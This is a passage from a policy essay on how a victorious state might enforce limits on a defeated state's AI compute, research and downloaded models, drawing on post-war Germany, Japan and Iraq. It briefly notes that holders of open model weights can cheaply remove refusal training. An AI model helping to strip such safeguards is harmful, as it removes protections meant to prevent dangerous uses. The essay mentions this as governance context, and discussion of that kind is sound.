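Inspectors enforcing limits on a state's computing power would face the same mixture of honest declarations, false ones and poor record-keeping. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), by two researchers at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and divides enforcement into three jobs: keeping the chips in monitored sites within the rules, making sure that new chips go only to such sites, and finding undeclared chips. Most of the proposals concentrate on monitored sites and cover the other two jobs in less detail.

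Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering every AI chip into a limited number of monitored data centres. Inspectors would have physical access, backed by tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure electricity use and network traffic. They would also rerun some of the declared work to check that it gave the results the operator had reported. If any doubt remained, they would cut the power to the chips and make sure it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be enough, mainly because switching off a data centre is a reliable last resort, but they accept that some of the less drastic methods are unfinished.

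Cameras would probably be less useful here than they were in Iraq. Film of a missile factory shows whether workers are building missiles, but a server looks the same whatever it is computing. Inspectors would depend on measurements and on rerunning the servers' computations.

Inspectors would also have to watch all the time. Ten thousand H100s can pass the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, so an inspector who visited once a month would learn of a violation after the model was finished. Mark Daley, who runs AI policy at a Canadian university, makes this point about treaties in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Foch's decision to station officers in Essen would be a better example to follow than surprise visits.

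Koopmanschap and Barten think it is feasible to control new chips because so few companies make them. Under their plan, inspectors would track each chip from the factory to the data centre, and any plant they could not track would have to halt production. A victor dealing with one defeated state would need a smaller version, comparing exporters' records with what arrived, as the UN did with Iraq's dual-use imports.

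### Counting the chips that already exist

Inspectors looking for undeclared chips should have a better inventory to start from than the Allies had in 1919. Chips are easier to trace than rifles because they come from a few sellers who keep records. Epoch AI, a research group, has used public sources to estimate who owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to a company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China, and the rest belonged to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million and leave about a million unaccounted for.

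Knowing who owns chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres, although it was looking only for the largest ones. A victor could do much better inside a defeated state, because it could demand companies' accounts, customs records and delivery notes, and then ask foreign suppliers for their copies. UNSCOM uncovered the purchases behind Iraq's VX nerve agent in this way.

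Suppose a state owned 10,000 H100s before the war and inspectors accounted for 95 per cent of them, a figure borrowed from the general inspection in Germany. The missing 500, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 58 days. Under the strict ceiling worked out earlier, the whole country would be allowed 80 chips, so the inventory would have to be accurate to within 1 per cent, which few companies could manage for their own equipment after a war.

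Bombing data centres would make it harder to account for the state's chips. If a victor destroyed a data centre before anyone had listed its contents, the state could claim that all its missing chips had been inside, and that would be hard to disprove. Iraq's secret destruction of its own weapons caused the same problem. A victor that expected to inspect later would have a reason to capture or disable data centres rather than destroy them, and to insist that the state hand over its broken chips for counting.

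### How small a site can inspectors find?

Analysts can spot large data centres from space without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts. They equate this with 10,000 H100-equivalents, though servers and cooling would bring the power use of that many chips nearer 14 megawatts. They base their conclusion on one program that detects data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

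Four is a very small number, and the paper acknowledges that its threshold rests on a single open analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But smaller sites are harder to find, because a big data centre needs unusual equipment and a lot of electricity, while a small one resembles the ordinary buildings around it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary business customers each use at least as much power as a site of that size.

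These limits apply to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding sites, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out an undiscovered cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

Whether such a cluster matters depends on what the victor has forbidden. Four of the eight proposals set a hard limit on training runs, and those limits range from 10^24 FLOP to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. The time that a hidden cluster needs to reach a limit is:

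days needed = limit in FLOP ÷ (chips × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds)

Ten thousand H100s would perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. In 90 days they would perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, thirty times the strictest limit.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | Prospects of finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months | Good; difficult to conceal |
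| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years | Good, unless the state is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years | Poor |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years | Very poor from outside |

The times assume that the chips never stop and that the state can make them work together efficiently, so a real project would take longer. A limit of 10^27 is fairly easy to police, because breaking it within a year would take nearly 80,000 H100s, and a site that large is hard to miss. A state could break a limit of 10^24 with the 80 chips allowed under the strict ceiling, and satellites would not help detect this.

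Better algorithms move every state towards the bottom of the table by reducing the number of chips it needs. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as it has recently, it falls tenfold in a little over two years. A model that once needed a cluster of 10,000 chips would then need 1,000, and inspectors who could probably have found the larger site would probably miss the smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make the search for hidden chips fail before either of the other jobs does. A victor could delay the problem by finding as many chips as possible in the first months and keeping new ones out, so that it would not have to repeat the whole search.

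The strike on Sharif University is a test of this reasoning. Iran's main AI centre was far too small for satellites to identify reliably, but the government had publicly announced its national platform. A state that wants its researchers and companies to use its computers has to tell them the computers exist.

### Tips, visits and rewards

Inspectors would need information about where to go, because they could not make up for weak detection by visiting every building. At the pace of the commission in Germany, they could make about 10,000 visits a year. If the country had 50,000 buildings large enough to hold a small cluster, visiting each one once would take five years, and by then the early results would be long out of date.

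That information would mostly come from people. A large cluster needs buyers, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk. Rewards could help. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2025, so a reward of 2.5 per cent of the chips' value, the Allies' old rate, would be about $7.5 million for exposing a cluster of 10,000. For a cluster of 100 it would be $75,000, still a tempting sum in a country that has just lost a war. But inspectors need informers most at small sites, and a site with 100 chips might have only a handful of staff, all chosen for their loyalty.

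Informers also take risks that money may not make up for. UNMOVIC's inspectors worried that a careless question in an interview could put an Iraqi scientist in danger from the government. A victor without troops in the country could promise rewards but would struggle to protect informers.

### What a victor could do that treaty inspectors cannot

Treaty inspectors work for governments that are also being inspected, or could be. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and underground tests stayed legal. Daley uses the episode to show that fear of spying limits inspections as much as technology does. Governments restrict access to protect their secrets, which leaves doubts and leads to demands for more access. Software that is better at detecting violations may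 not help, because it is also better at extracting secrets.

A victor would avoid most of the limits on treaty inspectors, because it would not have to open its own data centres in return and might be happy to learn the loser's secrets. It could read every company's computing records. It could also fly over the country at will and order electricity companies to hand over their data, which treaty inspectors can't count on being able to do. Low flights alone would reveal little, since a small data centre looks ordinary from any height, but electricity bills and delivery records would narrow down which buildings to inspect.

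A victor's most useful power might simply be to order every AI chip above some modest speed into a few named data centres and treat possession of one anywhere else as a violation. Inspectors who found chips in a warehouse would not have to prove what they had been used for, which is the hardest thing to establish in ordinary AI arms control. Hospitals and universities would have to use their chips remotely, with inspectors watching, and many would hate it.

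A victor would also not need anyone else's permission to inspect. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied the inspection arrangements in 33 arms control treaties. It found that governments tend not to call for challenge inspections, which investigate a suspected violation, when the suspected state has a powerful ally. An occupying army could inspect despite such an ally, at least until the occupier could no longer risk offending it.

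Staffing would be a problem for either kind of inspector. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes so fast that inspectors would have to keep rewriting their procedures. A victor could borrow engineers from its own AI companies, but they would be examining the work of their employers' competitors. German factory owners suspected the British of a similar conflict of interest after 1945.

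Governments also lent UNSCOM excellent experts free of charge, and Iraq accused those experts of working for their own intelligence services. UNMOVIC instead put its inspectors on UN contracts and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any back. It judged the change worthwhile, though it suspected that some governments shared less intelligence as a result. A victor's own inspectors could hardly claim to be neutral, and the loser would have good reason to treat them as spies.

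The Iraqi case also shows that a legal right of access achieves little by itself. UNSCOM could legally go anywhere, but the same arrangements included language on respecting Iraq's sovereignty, which Iraq cited to dispute access to ministries, military headquarters and presidential sites. UNSCOM's access depended on how the Security Council would respond to a refusal, up to and including bombing, and the Council's members increasingly disagreed about what to do.

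A victor would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Daley argues that no instrument can settle this, because "adequate" verification is a political judgement, and opponents of an agreement can always describe some violation that it might miss. Iraq suffered from the lack of an agreed stopping point. For chips, the acceptable uncertainty could depend on the compute limit. If the victor forbids runs above 10^27 FLOP, it could accept losing track of 500 H100s, which would need about 160 years to complete a run of that size. With a limit of 10^24, the same chips could reach it in two months, so the inspectors could never safely declare that they had finished.

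## Restricting research, researchers and trained models

Even if inspectors found every chip in a defeated state, it could still improve its AI. Its researchers could learn to do more with the chips they were allowed, and anyone with an internet connection could download a model trained elsewhere. After 1945 the Allies tried to control knowledge as well as factories in Germany and Japan. They banned some research, required licences for other research, destroyed equipment and took scientists away.

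### Control Council Law No. 25

The Allied Control Council restricted research in Germany mainly through *Law No. 25* of 29 April 1946, which treated applied and fundamental research differently. Applied research meant work to put scientific knowledge to industrial use, build pilot plants, improve a manufacturing process or test new devices in the field. Fundamental research meant exploratory work to discover new knowledge, theories, laws of nature or materials.

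The law banned applied research on anything mainly military and on the subjects listed in Schedule A, which included applied nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rockets, jet engines, shipbuilding, radar and electronic coding. Schedule A also covered the remote or automatic control of vehicles, aircraft, ships and missiles, which would include most of the work on a modern drone. Laboratories needed written permission from the commander of their occupation zone to research subjects listed in Schedule B, such as radio communication, electronic valves, ball bearings, synthetic oil and synthetic rubber.

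Scientists doing fundamental research had more freedom. The law banned their work only if it was mainly military or needed installations whose size or unusual construction would make them valuable for military research. A physicist could develop theories of the atomic nucleus after notifying the zone commander, but could not build a reactor. A victor could apply a similar rule to AI by letting researchers publish and run small experiments while forbidding anything that needs a large cluster.

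Every laboratory needed authorisation and had to register all its research and technical staff, list its equipment and open its accounts on demand. It also had to report every four months in enough detail for an expert to check its results. The Allies ordered the removal of senior scientists who had been more than nominal Nazis, but did not treat past weapons work alone as a reason for dismissal. Courts could sentence offenders to up to five years in prison or up to fifteen years of hard labour, and in serious cases to death or hard labour for life.

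### How the Allies enforced it

The law's key terms were vague, and each military governor enforced it in his own zone, so practice soon differed between zones. *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (O'Reagan, 2014) reports that the British officials responsible for research had little faith in the law. In June 1948 they wrote that it was "largely designed to combat a danger which does not exist". They feared atomic energy, germ warfare, guided missiles, chemical weapons and some unknown discovery that would win the next war. The first four would need a good deal of industry, which they expected to detect easily. They could not foresee the unknown discovery, with or without a law. They kept the law anyway, partly because the laboratories' reports were useful to British intelligence.

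The same reports reached American intelligence. The CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) is a nearly 500-page index of the files that laboratories in the American zone submitted between 1946 and 1948. Each file could contain ten kinds of form, including a personal sheet on every individual. The index lists people working on radio and television sets, but anyone looking for a weapons project also had to read past entries for a woman in Berlin who made fingernail preparations, a botanist extracting cellulose from papyrus, and an institute studying how fish stiffen after death.

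An American planner warned in 1945 that years would pass without any sign of subversive science, that interest would fade, and that it would become very hard to keep good scientific inspectors. The planner suggested giving research fellowships at German universities to people who would also act as observers. The French drew up a similar scheme to place trainees in German laboratories, but eventually decided that trainees made poor intelligence agents. The director of a French school of chemistry had argued from the start that only experienced scientists would see through German deception.

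In September 1949 the three western powers brought in a milder law (*Gesetz Nr. 23* (1949), Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt). Laboratories working on subjects that were neither banned nor licensed now only had to notify the authorities and send in a yearly summary. The maximum penalty became life imprisonment, and German state governments took over enforcement. Research on ball bearings no longer needed a licence, and research on shipbuilding, previously banned, was now allowed with one. Applied research on nuclear physics, aircraft and rockets remained illegal, and work on valves still needed permission. The rules covered mathematics as well as science and engineering, so a similar law today would apply to someone designing better training algorithms on paper.

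Under the Occupation Statute (reprinted in the Federal Register, 1949), the western powers also kept control of disarmament, "including related fields of scientific research". Most of the remaining limits on research lapsed in May 1955, when West Germany regained nearly full sovereignty.

### Did the law hold back German computing?

Neither list included computers, though research on valves, then their most important component, needed a licence. Germany had started early, with Konrad Zuse completing the Z3, a programmable computer made of telephone relays, in Berlin in 1941. But West Germany's first computer to use valves, the G1, came into service in Göttingen only in 1952, four years after engineers in Manchester ran a program on an electronic computer.

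The G1's history suggests that the law was a weak obstacle. Heinz Billing built it at an institute of the Max Planck Society, the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. The Control Council dissolved the Kaiser Wilhelm Society in July 1946, partly because it had done war work. Two months later, the British let it restart in their zone under the new name, after a well-connected British scientist advised that the Allies objected mostly to the old name.

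Shortages of money and parts were probably bigger obstacles than licences. France, which was under no imposed research law, got its first electronic computers at about the same time as West Germany. But the occupation did drive people abroad. Helmut Schreyer, who had designed valve circuits for Zuse's wartime work, emigrated to Brazil. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, who had worked on radar in Germany during the war, moved to a laboratory near Paris and invented a form of transistor there in 1948, independently of the American inventors. Within a few years both were back in Germany with more experience, Welker at Siemens and Mataré running a semiconductor company in Düsseldorf.

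The bans probably did more damage than the licensing. West German engineers could not legally work on aircraft for a decade, and when the industry restarted in the mid-1950s, it first built foreign designs under licence.

### Japan's cyclotrons

In Japan the Allies went further and destroyed scientific instruments. On 24 November 1945 American troops began to break up the country's cyclotrons, a type of particle accelerator, in Tokyo, Osaka and Kyoto. They dumped the remains of the Tokyo machines in the sea. The largest cyclotron, which had a magnet of about 200 tons, belonged to Riken, a research institute where the physicist Yoshio Nishina had led a small wartime project on an atomic bomb. The project did not come close to producing a weapon, and Nishina wanted to use the cyclotron for biology and medicine.

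Physicists and chemists at Oak Ridge, who had helped make the bombs dropped on Japan, protested angrily that anyone unable to tell a research instrument from a gun should not hold authority. Washington had issued the order to destroy Japan's cyclotrons in the name of the secretary of war, Robert Patterson, who admitted that it was a mistake. A cyclotron could produce only traces of the materials for a bomb.

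The occupiers also banned research on atomic energy until the occupation ended in April 1952. The ban hindered experiments much more than theory. In occupied Tokyo, with little more than paper, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga did much of the work on quantum electrodynamics for which he shared a Nobel prize. Experimental physicists had to wait to rebuild their cyclotrons. Ernest Lawrence, the American who invented the cyclotron, encouraged them to do so when he visited Japan in 1951, and Riken had a small one running the next year.

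Japan's first nuclear reactor started up in August 1957 and West Germany's that October. Both came from American suppliers. The two countries recovered soon after Washington decided to help, which suggests that the bans had worked mainly by cutting off foreign equipment.

AI researchers fall between Tomonaga and the experimenters. They can think of new methods without much hardware, but they usually have to train models to test them. A tight limit on chips would therefore slow a state's research even if the victor did not restrict research by law.

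### Taking the scientists

The Allies also wanted German knowledge for themselves. In a mission called Alsos, British and American teams hunted for German nuclear scientists and held ten of them in an English country house for six months. Through Operation Paperclip, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German specialists after the war, many of them rocket engineers. In October 1946 the Soviet Union moved more than 2,000 specialists east in a few days and gave most of them no choice.

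Julius Edelstein, a former adviser on reparations to the American secretary of state, described the contest for German science in *Science as Reparations* (1948), an article in a magazine for physicists. American investigators copied technical papers from factories, mines and hiding places, and the Commerce Department sold copies to any company. The government made German-owned patents available to American firms for a nominal fee. In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States of taking $10 billion worth of information and demanded the same amount in goods. The American secretary of state replied with a letter showing that a Soviet trading company had been collecting the same information from the Commerce Department.

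Edelstein thought that most of the scientists the United States recruited were not eminent enough to justify overlooking their Nazi pasts, and noted that competition with the Soviet Union had replaced the original aim of disarming Germany. By 1948 a scientist the western powers restricted too harshly might accept a Soviet offer, and British officials began planning ways to keep good scientists in the western zones.

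O'Reagan argues that the documents were less useful than the investigators had hoped. Much of the best information came from visiting factories and talking to the people who ran them, because a lot of engineering skill is never written down. French planners concluded that moving scientists, or even whole laboratories, would destroy most of their value for decades. That was a disadvantage for a country that wanted German skills, but it would suit a victor that mainly wanted to deprive the loser of them.

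But removing scientists leaves their students behind. According to British officials' figures, 29,400 Germans were studying science and technology in 1946–47, compared with 15,860 in 1934–35. French science officials argued that limiting German research depended above all on controlling who trained as a scientist and what they studied, but no occupier kept up such controls for long.

A victor trying to weaken a state's AI programme by taking its researchers would find it easier at first than the Allies did, because few people have the key skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. A defeated middle power might have only a few dozen people who had ever carried out a large training run. The victor could offer them well-paid jobs, as the United States did with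 German engineers. It could also pay them to do harmless work at home, as the International Science and Technology Center has done with former Soviet weapons scientists since 1994. But the state could hire replacements, and its emigrants could keep advising it by video call.

### Why research undermines a fixed ceiling

A victor has a strong reason to care about AI research because rising algorithmic efficiency weakens any fixed limit on compute. The usual estimate is that efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a state held to a fixed compute ceiling could do three times as much after one year and 81 times as much after four.

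Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Four years later, a run of that size would produce a model as good as one that would have taken 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began. That is about twice the compute Meta used for the largest model in its Llama 3 family, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024. To hold the state to its original level of ability, the victor would have to cut the limit by a factor of 81, to about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The strict ceiling worked out earlier, 80 H100s for a whole country, would have to fall to a single chip.

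The estimate comes from researchers at Epoch AI, who in 2024 compared more than 200 results from language models built between 2012 and 2023. Their central figure was the eight-month halving time, which is slightly slower than tripling each year. Their margin of error ran from five months to fourteen, and it makes an enormous difference over four years:

| Compute needed halves every | Gain in efficiency after one year | Gain after four years | Equivalent of the original 80-chip ceiling |
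|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 11 times | 7 chips |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 64 times | 1 chip |
| 7.6 months (tripling each year) | 3 times | 81 times | 1 chip |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 780 times | A tenth of a chip |

The trend may have changed since 2023. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the rate had reached about four times a year, which would give a 256-fold gain after four years. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past gain had come from the Transformer, and that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than the usual estimate implies. If they are right, a state under a low ceiling would gain less than 81-fold in that time, perhaps far less, though nobody has measured the rate for a country confined to small clusters.

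Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, equal to about two years' progress. If a victor lowered its compute ceiling on a fixed schedule, an advance like that would leave the ceiling too high. The victor would also have to keep tightening the limit on the defeated state's economy every year, whereas the Allies had to keep raising Germany's steel limit.

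### Banning AI research

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware. Their draft agreement covers better methods for training general-purpose models, training methods that would evade monitoring by using scattered computers, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must forbid. Countries could not fund, host, teach or publish forbidden research.

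The draft leaves most applications unrestricted, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Law No. 25 did nearly the opposite, leaving most general knowledge free and banning its military uses. A victor worried about drones would want something like Law No. 25, whereas one worried about superintelligence would want something like the draft. A victor worried about both would end up restricting most of the state's AI research.

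To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors inside the riskiest organisations. Inspectors monitoring permitted training runs would also look for unfamiliar methods as evidence of secret research.

Whether the victor could enforce restrictions on researchers depends on how many people it has to watch. Scher and colleagues put the number of people who attend the top AI conferences at about 70,000 worldwide. If a defeated state had 1 per cent of them, inspectors could interview all 700 twice a year by seeing about 27 a week. The Allied commission in Germany after 1919 made several times that many visits. But millions of people, possibly tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. One per cent of that group could be 100,000 people or more, and a talented student among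 them could work on a better algorithm at home.

The draft cites American precedents that had mixed results. The United States treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article. American export rules also treated strong encryption software as a weapon until 1996. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it spread abroad despite the rules. His publisher later printed the code as a book, which anyone could legally export and scan back into a computer.

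A ban that applied only to the defeated state would have a more basic weakness, because its researchers could still read and use whatever everyone else published. The draft would bind every country to try to prevent this. A victor acting alone would have to persuade its own scientists, and those of its rivals, to stop publishing. Otherwise the defeated state would lose only the new methods its own researchers would have contributed, and it would make the gains in the table almost as fast.

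Isolating a defeated state's scientists did not work especially well in the past either. After the First World War, international scientific organisations excluded Germans, but in 1925 Werner Heisenberg, working in Göttingen, produced the first complete version of quantum mechanics.

**Freedom of inquiry.** Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue that it is necessary because continued research would eventually make ordinary home computers powerful enough to be dangerous, and governments would then have to monitor them. They acknowledge that rulers could abuse a system for tracking researchers, but argue that an uncontrolled race to superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of a few people.

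That defence depends on the ban applying to everyone and on the danger being as great as they believe. Neither condition holds when an ordinary victor forbids a defeated country's universities to teach methods that the victor's own universities go on developing. Scientists in the defeated country would see the ban as an attempt to keep it backward, much as German workers saw the dismantling of steelworks, and the best of them would have good reason to leave. Such a broad ban could also hold back civilian work, because the method that makes a drone's guidance system cheaper to train may do the same for software that reads hospital scans.

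I think the evidence makes a broad ban hard to justify, but a victor might benefit from narrower rules. It could forbid specific military applications and require licences for experiments above a certain size, using the data centres to check compliance. British officials in Germany had come close to this position by 1948, when they decided that any research worth worrying about would need equipment they could see.

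### Models that anyone can download

Even a perfect research ban would leave the state free to use other people's models. Anyone can copy the published weights of open-weight models, and in late 2026 the best of these are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by some months. That lag is far smaller than any that export controls or bombing could reliably create, so a state can have AI close to the best in the world without training anything. The national platform that Iran lost in the strike on Sharif University ran on downloaded Chinese and American models.

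Getting a copy of an openly released model is easy. At 100 megabits a second, the 700 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1's weights would take less than 16 hours to download. Someone could also carry them across the border on a drive the size of a phone. Smaller models run on a single gaming computer. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can remove much of that training cheaply.

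The harder question is how much use the state could make of a model on the chips it was allowed. Take the strict ceiling of 80 H100s, or ten servers. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers generated nearly 15,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. A less skilled operator might manage a third of that:

10 servers × 5,000 tokens per second ÷ 25 tokens per second for each copy = 2,000 copies

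Two thousand copies could run continuously, each writing faster than most people read. The ceiling would have stopped the state from training a model of R1's size within a year, but would hardly have limited a ministry or weapons laboratory that wanted to use one.

A victor could try to control which models the permitted chips ran. Inspectors who already reran samples of a data centre's work could check that the operator had used weights from an approved list. Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would let them run a finished model but make it impractical to train a large one. Both measures would help in a monitored data centre. But Scher and colleagues consider it much harder to check that an existing model is not doing dangerous work than to check that nobody is training a new one, so they want to stop training before dangerous models exist. A victor,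 however, would probably be acting after capable weights had already spread.

It could also make possession of certain weights a crime. The Allies tried something similar with print in May 1946, when the Control Council ordered German libraries, bookshops and publishers to hand over Nazi and militarist literature for destruction. The Allies could collect books by the lorry-load, and publishers needed paper and a printing press to replace them. But anyone who kept one copy of a model could make a thousand more in a day, and inspectors would have to search every drive in the country to be sure none remained.

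Limiting chips would still limit how many people could use the model. In a country of 50 million, 2,000 copies would be one for every 25,000 people. The government would decide who got them and would probably serve the army before the hospitals.

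## Punishing violations

A limit on chips, research or models works only if the victor does something when the state breaks it, and does it soon enough. A limit holds only if the victor can respond before the state reaches the forbidden capability:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Governments can take a long time to decide how to respond to a violation, even after they detect it. In August 1998 Iraq openly stopped cooperating with UN weapons inspections, and American and British forces attacked 133 days later. A late punishment may still deter other states from cheating, but the cheat keeps whatever it gained in the meantime and may use it to resist.

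### The commitment problem

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why bargains like one in which the loser promises not to cheat and the victor promises not to attack again often fail. War costs both sides lives and money, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. He found two main reasons why rational leaders might fail to reach one. They hide how strong and determined they are, because bluffing can win them better terms. And no authority stands above states to make them keep their word, so they may be unable to commit to a deal that would suit them both.

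To illustrate the second reason, suppose a victor and a loser are dividing something worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting another war, and the victor would have a 90% chance of winning it. Fighting is then worth 80 to the victor and nothing to the loser, so any deal that gives the victor between 80 and 100 is at least as good as war for both.

Now suppose that new weapons guided by AI would cut the victor's chance of winning to 60 per cent in two years. By then, fighting would be worth 30 to the loser, so it would reject any deal that gave the victor more than 70. A victor who sees this coming does better by attacking now, for 80. Both sides would be better off if the loser could bind itself to accept 15 for good, but in two years it would have every reason to ask for more. In general:

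the victor attacks if: expected fall in its chance of winning > combined cost of war to both sides

In the example the fall is 30 points and the combined cost is 20.

The loser faces a similar problem. If it hands over its weapons or chips, it becomes easier to attack, and the victor can raise its demands. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO bombed his forces during the uprising in which he was killed. Powell (2006) argued that both problems have the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power that neither side can promise not to exploit.

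This gives the loser a reason to cheat and the victor a reason to keep pressing, even if neither is especially aggressive. In the example, if limits on AI kept the expected shift in power below 20 points, the victor would have no reason to attack, even without trust between the two sides.

### The London Ultimatum and the Ruhr

The armistice of November 1918 required Germany to hand over 5,000 heavy and field guns, 25,000 machine guns and 1,700 aircraft. Germany had done so by January. Some historians whom Tanner cites think the ease with which it complied helped to alarm the Allies, because it showed how strong Germany still was.

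Disarmament under the peace treaty went more slowly. Germany was supposed to finish by the end of March 1920, but at a conference that July the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, complained that it still had six times as much artillery as the treaty allowed. Tanner thinks the German government was delaying on purpose, hoping the Allies would soften the terms. France wanted to punish violations by occupying territory, while Britain preferred diplomatic pressure because it thought the Germans were acting in good faith and could not meet the deadlines.

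In March 1921, during a quarrel over reparations, Allied troops occupied Düsseldorf and two other Rhine ports. On 5 May the Allies sent the London Ultimatum, which threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless Germany accepted a schedule of reparations within six days and carried out its disarmament. The German cabinet had already resigned, and a new one accepted on 11 May. By the autumn, Germany had met most of the treaty's military terms. It had been destroying weapons for well over a year, but Tanner credits the ultimatum with visibly speeding up the work.

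French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923 over missed deliveries of coal and timber. The German government responded with passive resistance, which included refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. Inspections stopped for almost two years.

In 1921 Germany could keep foreign troops out of the Ruhr by giving in to Allied demands. By 1923 the troops were already there, and destroying more rifles would not have made them leave. France had also carried out its strongest threat over a different issue, so it had less left to threaten Germany with when the inspectors met resistance. In 1925 the Allies tried a milder punishment, keeping troops in part of the Rhineland past the agreed date for withdrawal. Many Germans suspected that France was using the violations as an excuse to keep the territory. After the Locarno agreements that December, the Allies largely stopped punishing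 violations.

Tanner argues that the treaty left Germany permanently vulnerable to armed coercion and that its leaders saw illegal rearmament as the only way to respond. This is the commitment problem from the loser's side. Tanner's argument seems too generous to General Hans von Seeckt, who ran the army for most of the 1920s and began planning to rearm in 1920. He also wanted Poland to disappear, which had little to do with self-defence.

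### Iraq, 1997 to 2003

Iraq repeatedly tested the inspectors' backers. In the autumn of 1997 it accused American inspectors of spying and expelled them. Russia negotiated their return within about a week. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by an American, and it was still refusing to open its "presidential sites". The United States and Britain sent more forces to the Gulf, and in February the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad and got an agreement to open eight of these sites. Inspectors entered them about a month later and found most of the buildings largely empty. The threat of force got the sites opened, but the negotiations gave Iraq plenty of time to move anything it wanted to hide.

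In August Iraq stopped cooperating with inspections of new sites, and on 31 October it ended cooperation with monitoring. On 14 November, with American bombers already in the air, it agreed to cooperate again. A month later the inspectors' chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing them. He withdrew his staff, and the United States and Britain bombed about 100 targets over four nights from 16 December.

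American commanders estimated that the four nights of strikes set Iraq's missile programme back by a year or more. But because of the bombing, the Security Council lost its best way of detecting violations. Iraq refused to let the inspectors return for almost four years, and it used that time to resume banned missile work.

Iraq also had good reason to doubt that complying would help it. The Security Council had promised in 1991 to lift the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq had disarmed. But in March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed a law making it American policy to support the removal of Saddam Hussein, and President Clinton signed it on the day Iraq ended all cooperation. Saddam had obstructed inspectors long before that, so American policy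 can't explain all of his behaviour.

A threat of force worked again in 2002. As American troops gathered in the Gulf, Iraq readmitted the inspectors, and in March 2003 it began destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which had flown beyond the permitted 150 kilometres in tests. It had destroyed about 70 when the invasion began. Two weeks before the invasion, Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the Security Council that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

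In 1998 the United States and Britain took months to act on a violation that nobody disputed. In 2003 they went to war over stockpiles that did not exist, before inspectors could finish checking for them. Fearon's point about hidden information helps explain how Iraq got into this position. Saddam told his American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

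### Bargaining with Iran

Iran was negotiating with the United States over its nuclear programme when Israel attacked it in June 2025. American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites. The two governments were negotiating again in February 2026 when the United States and Israel began the current war. Malekafzali (2026) writes in *The Surprising Reaction Inside Iran to Its War Victory* that both rounds of talks were only cover for preparing the attacks. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, told a regional summit on 4 December that his country had been attacked three times during negotiations, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*. Iran now wants a guarantee against another such attack, but it's hard to see what guarantee an American president could offer that Iran would believe.

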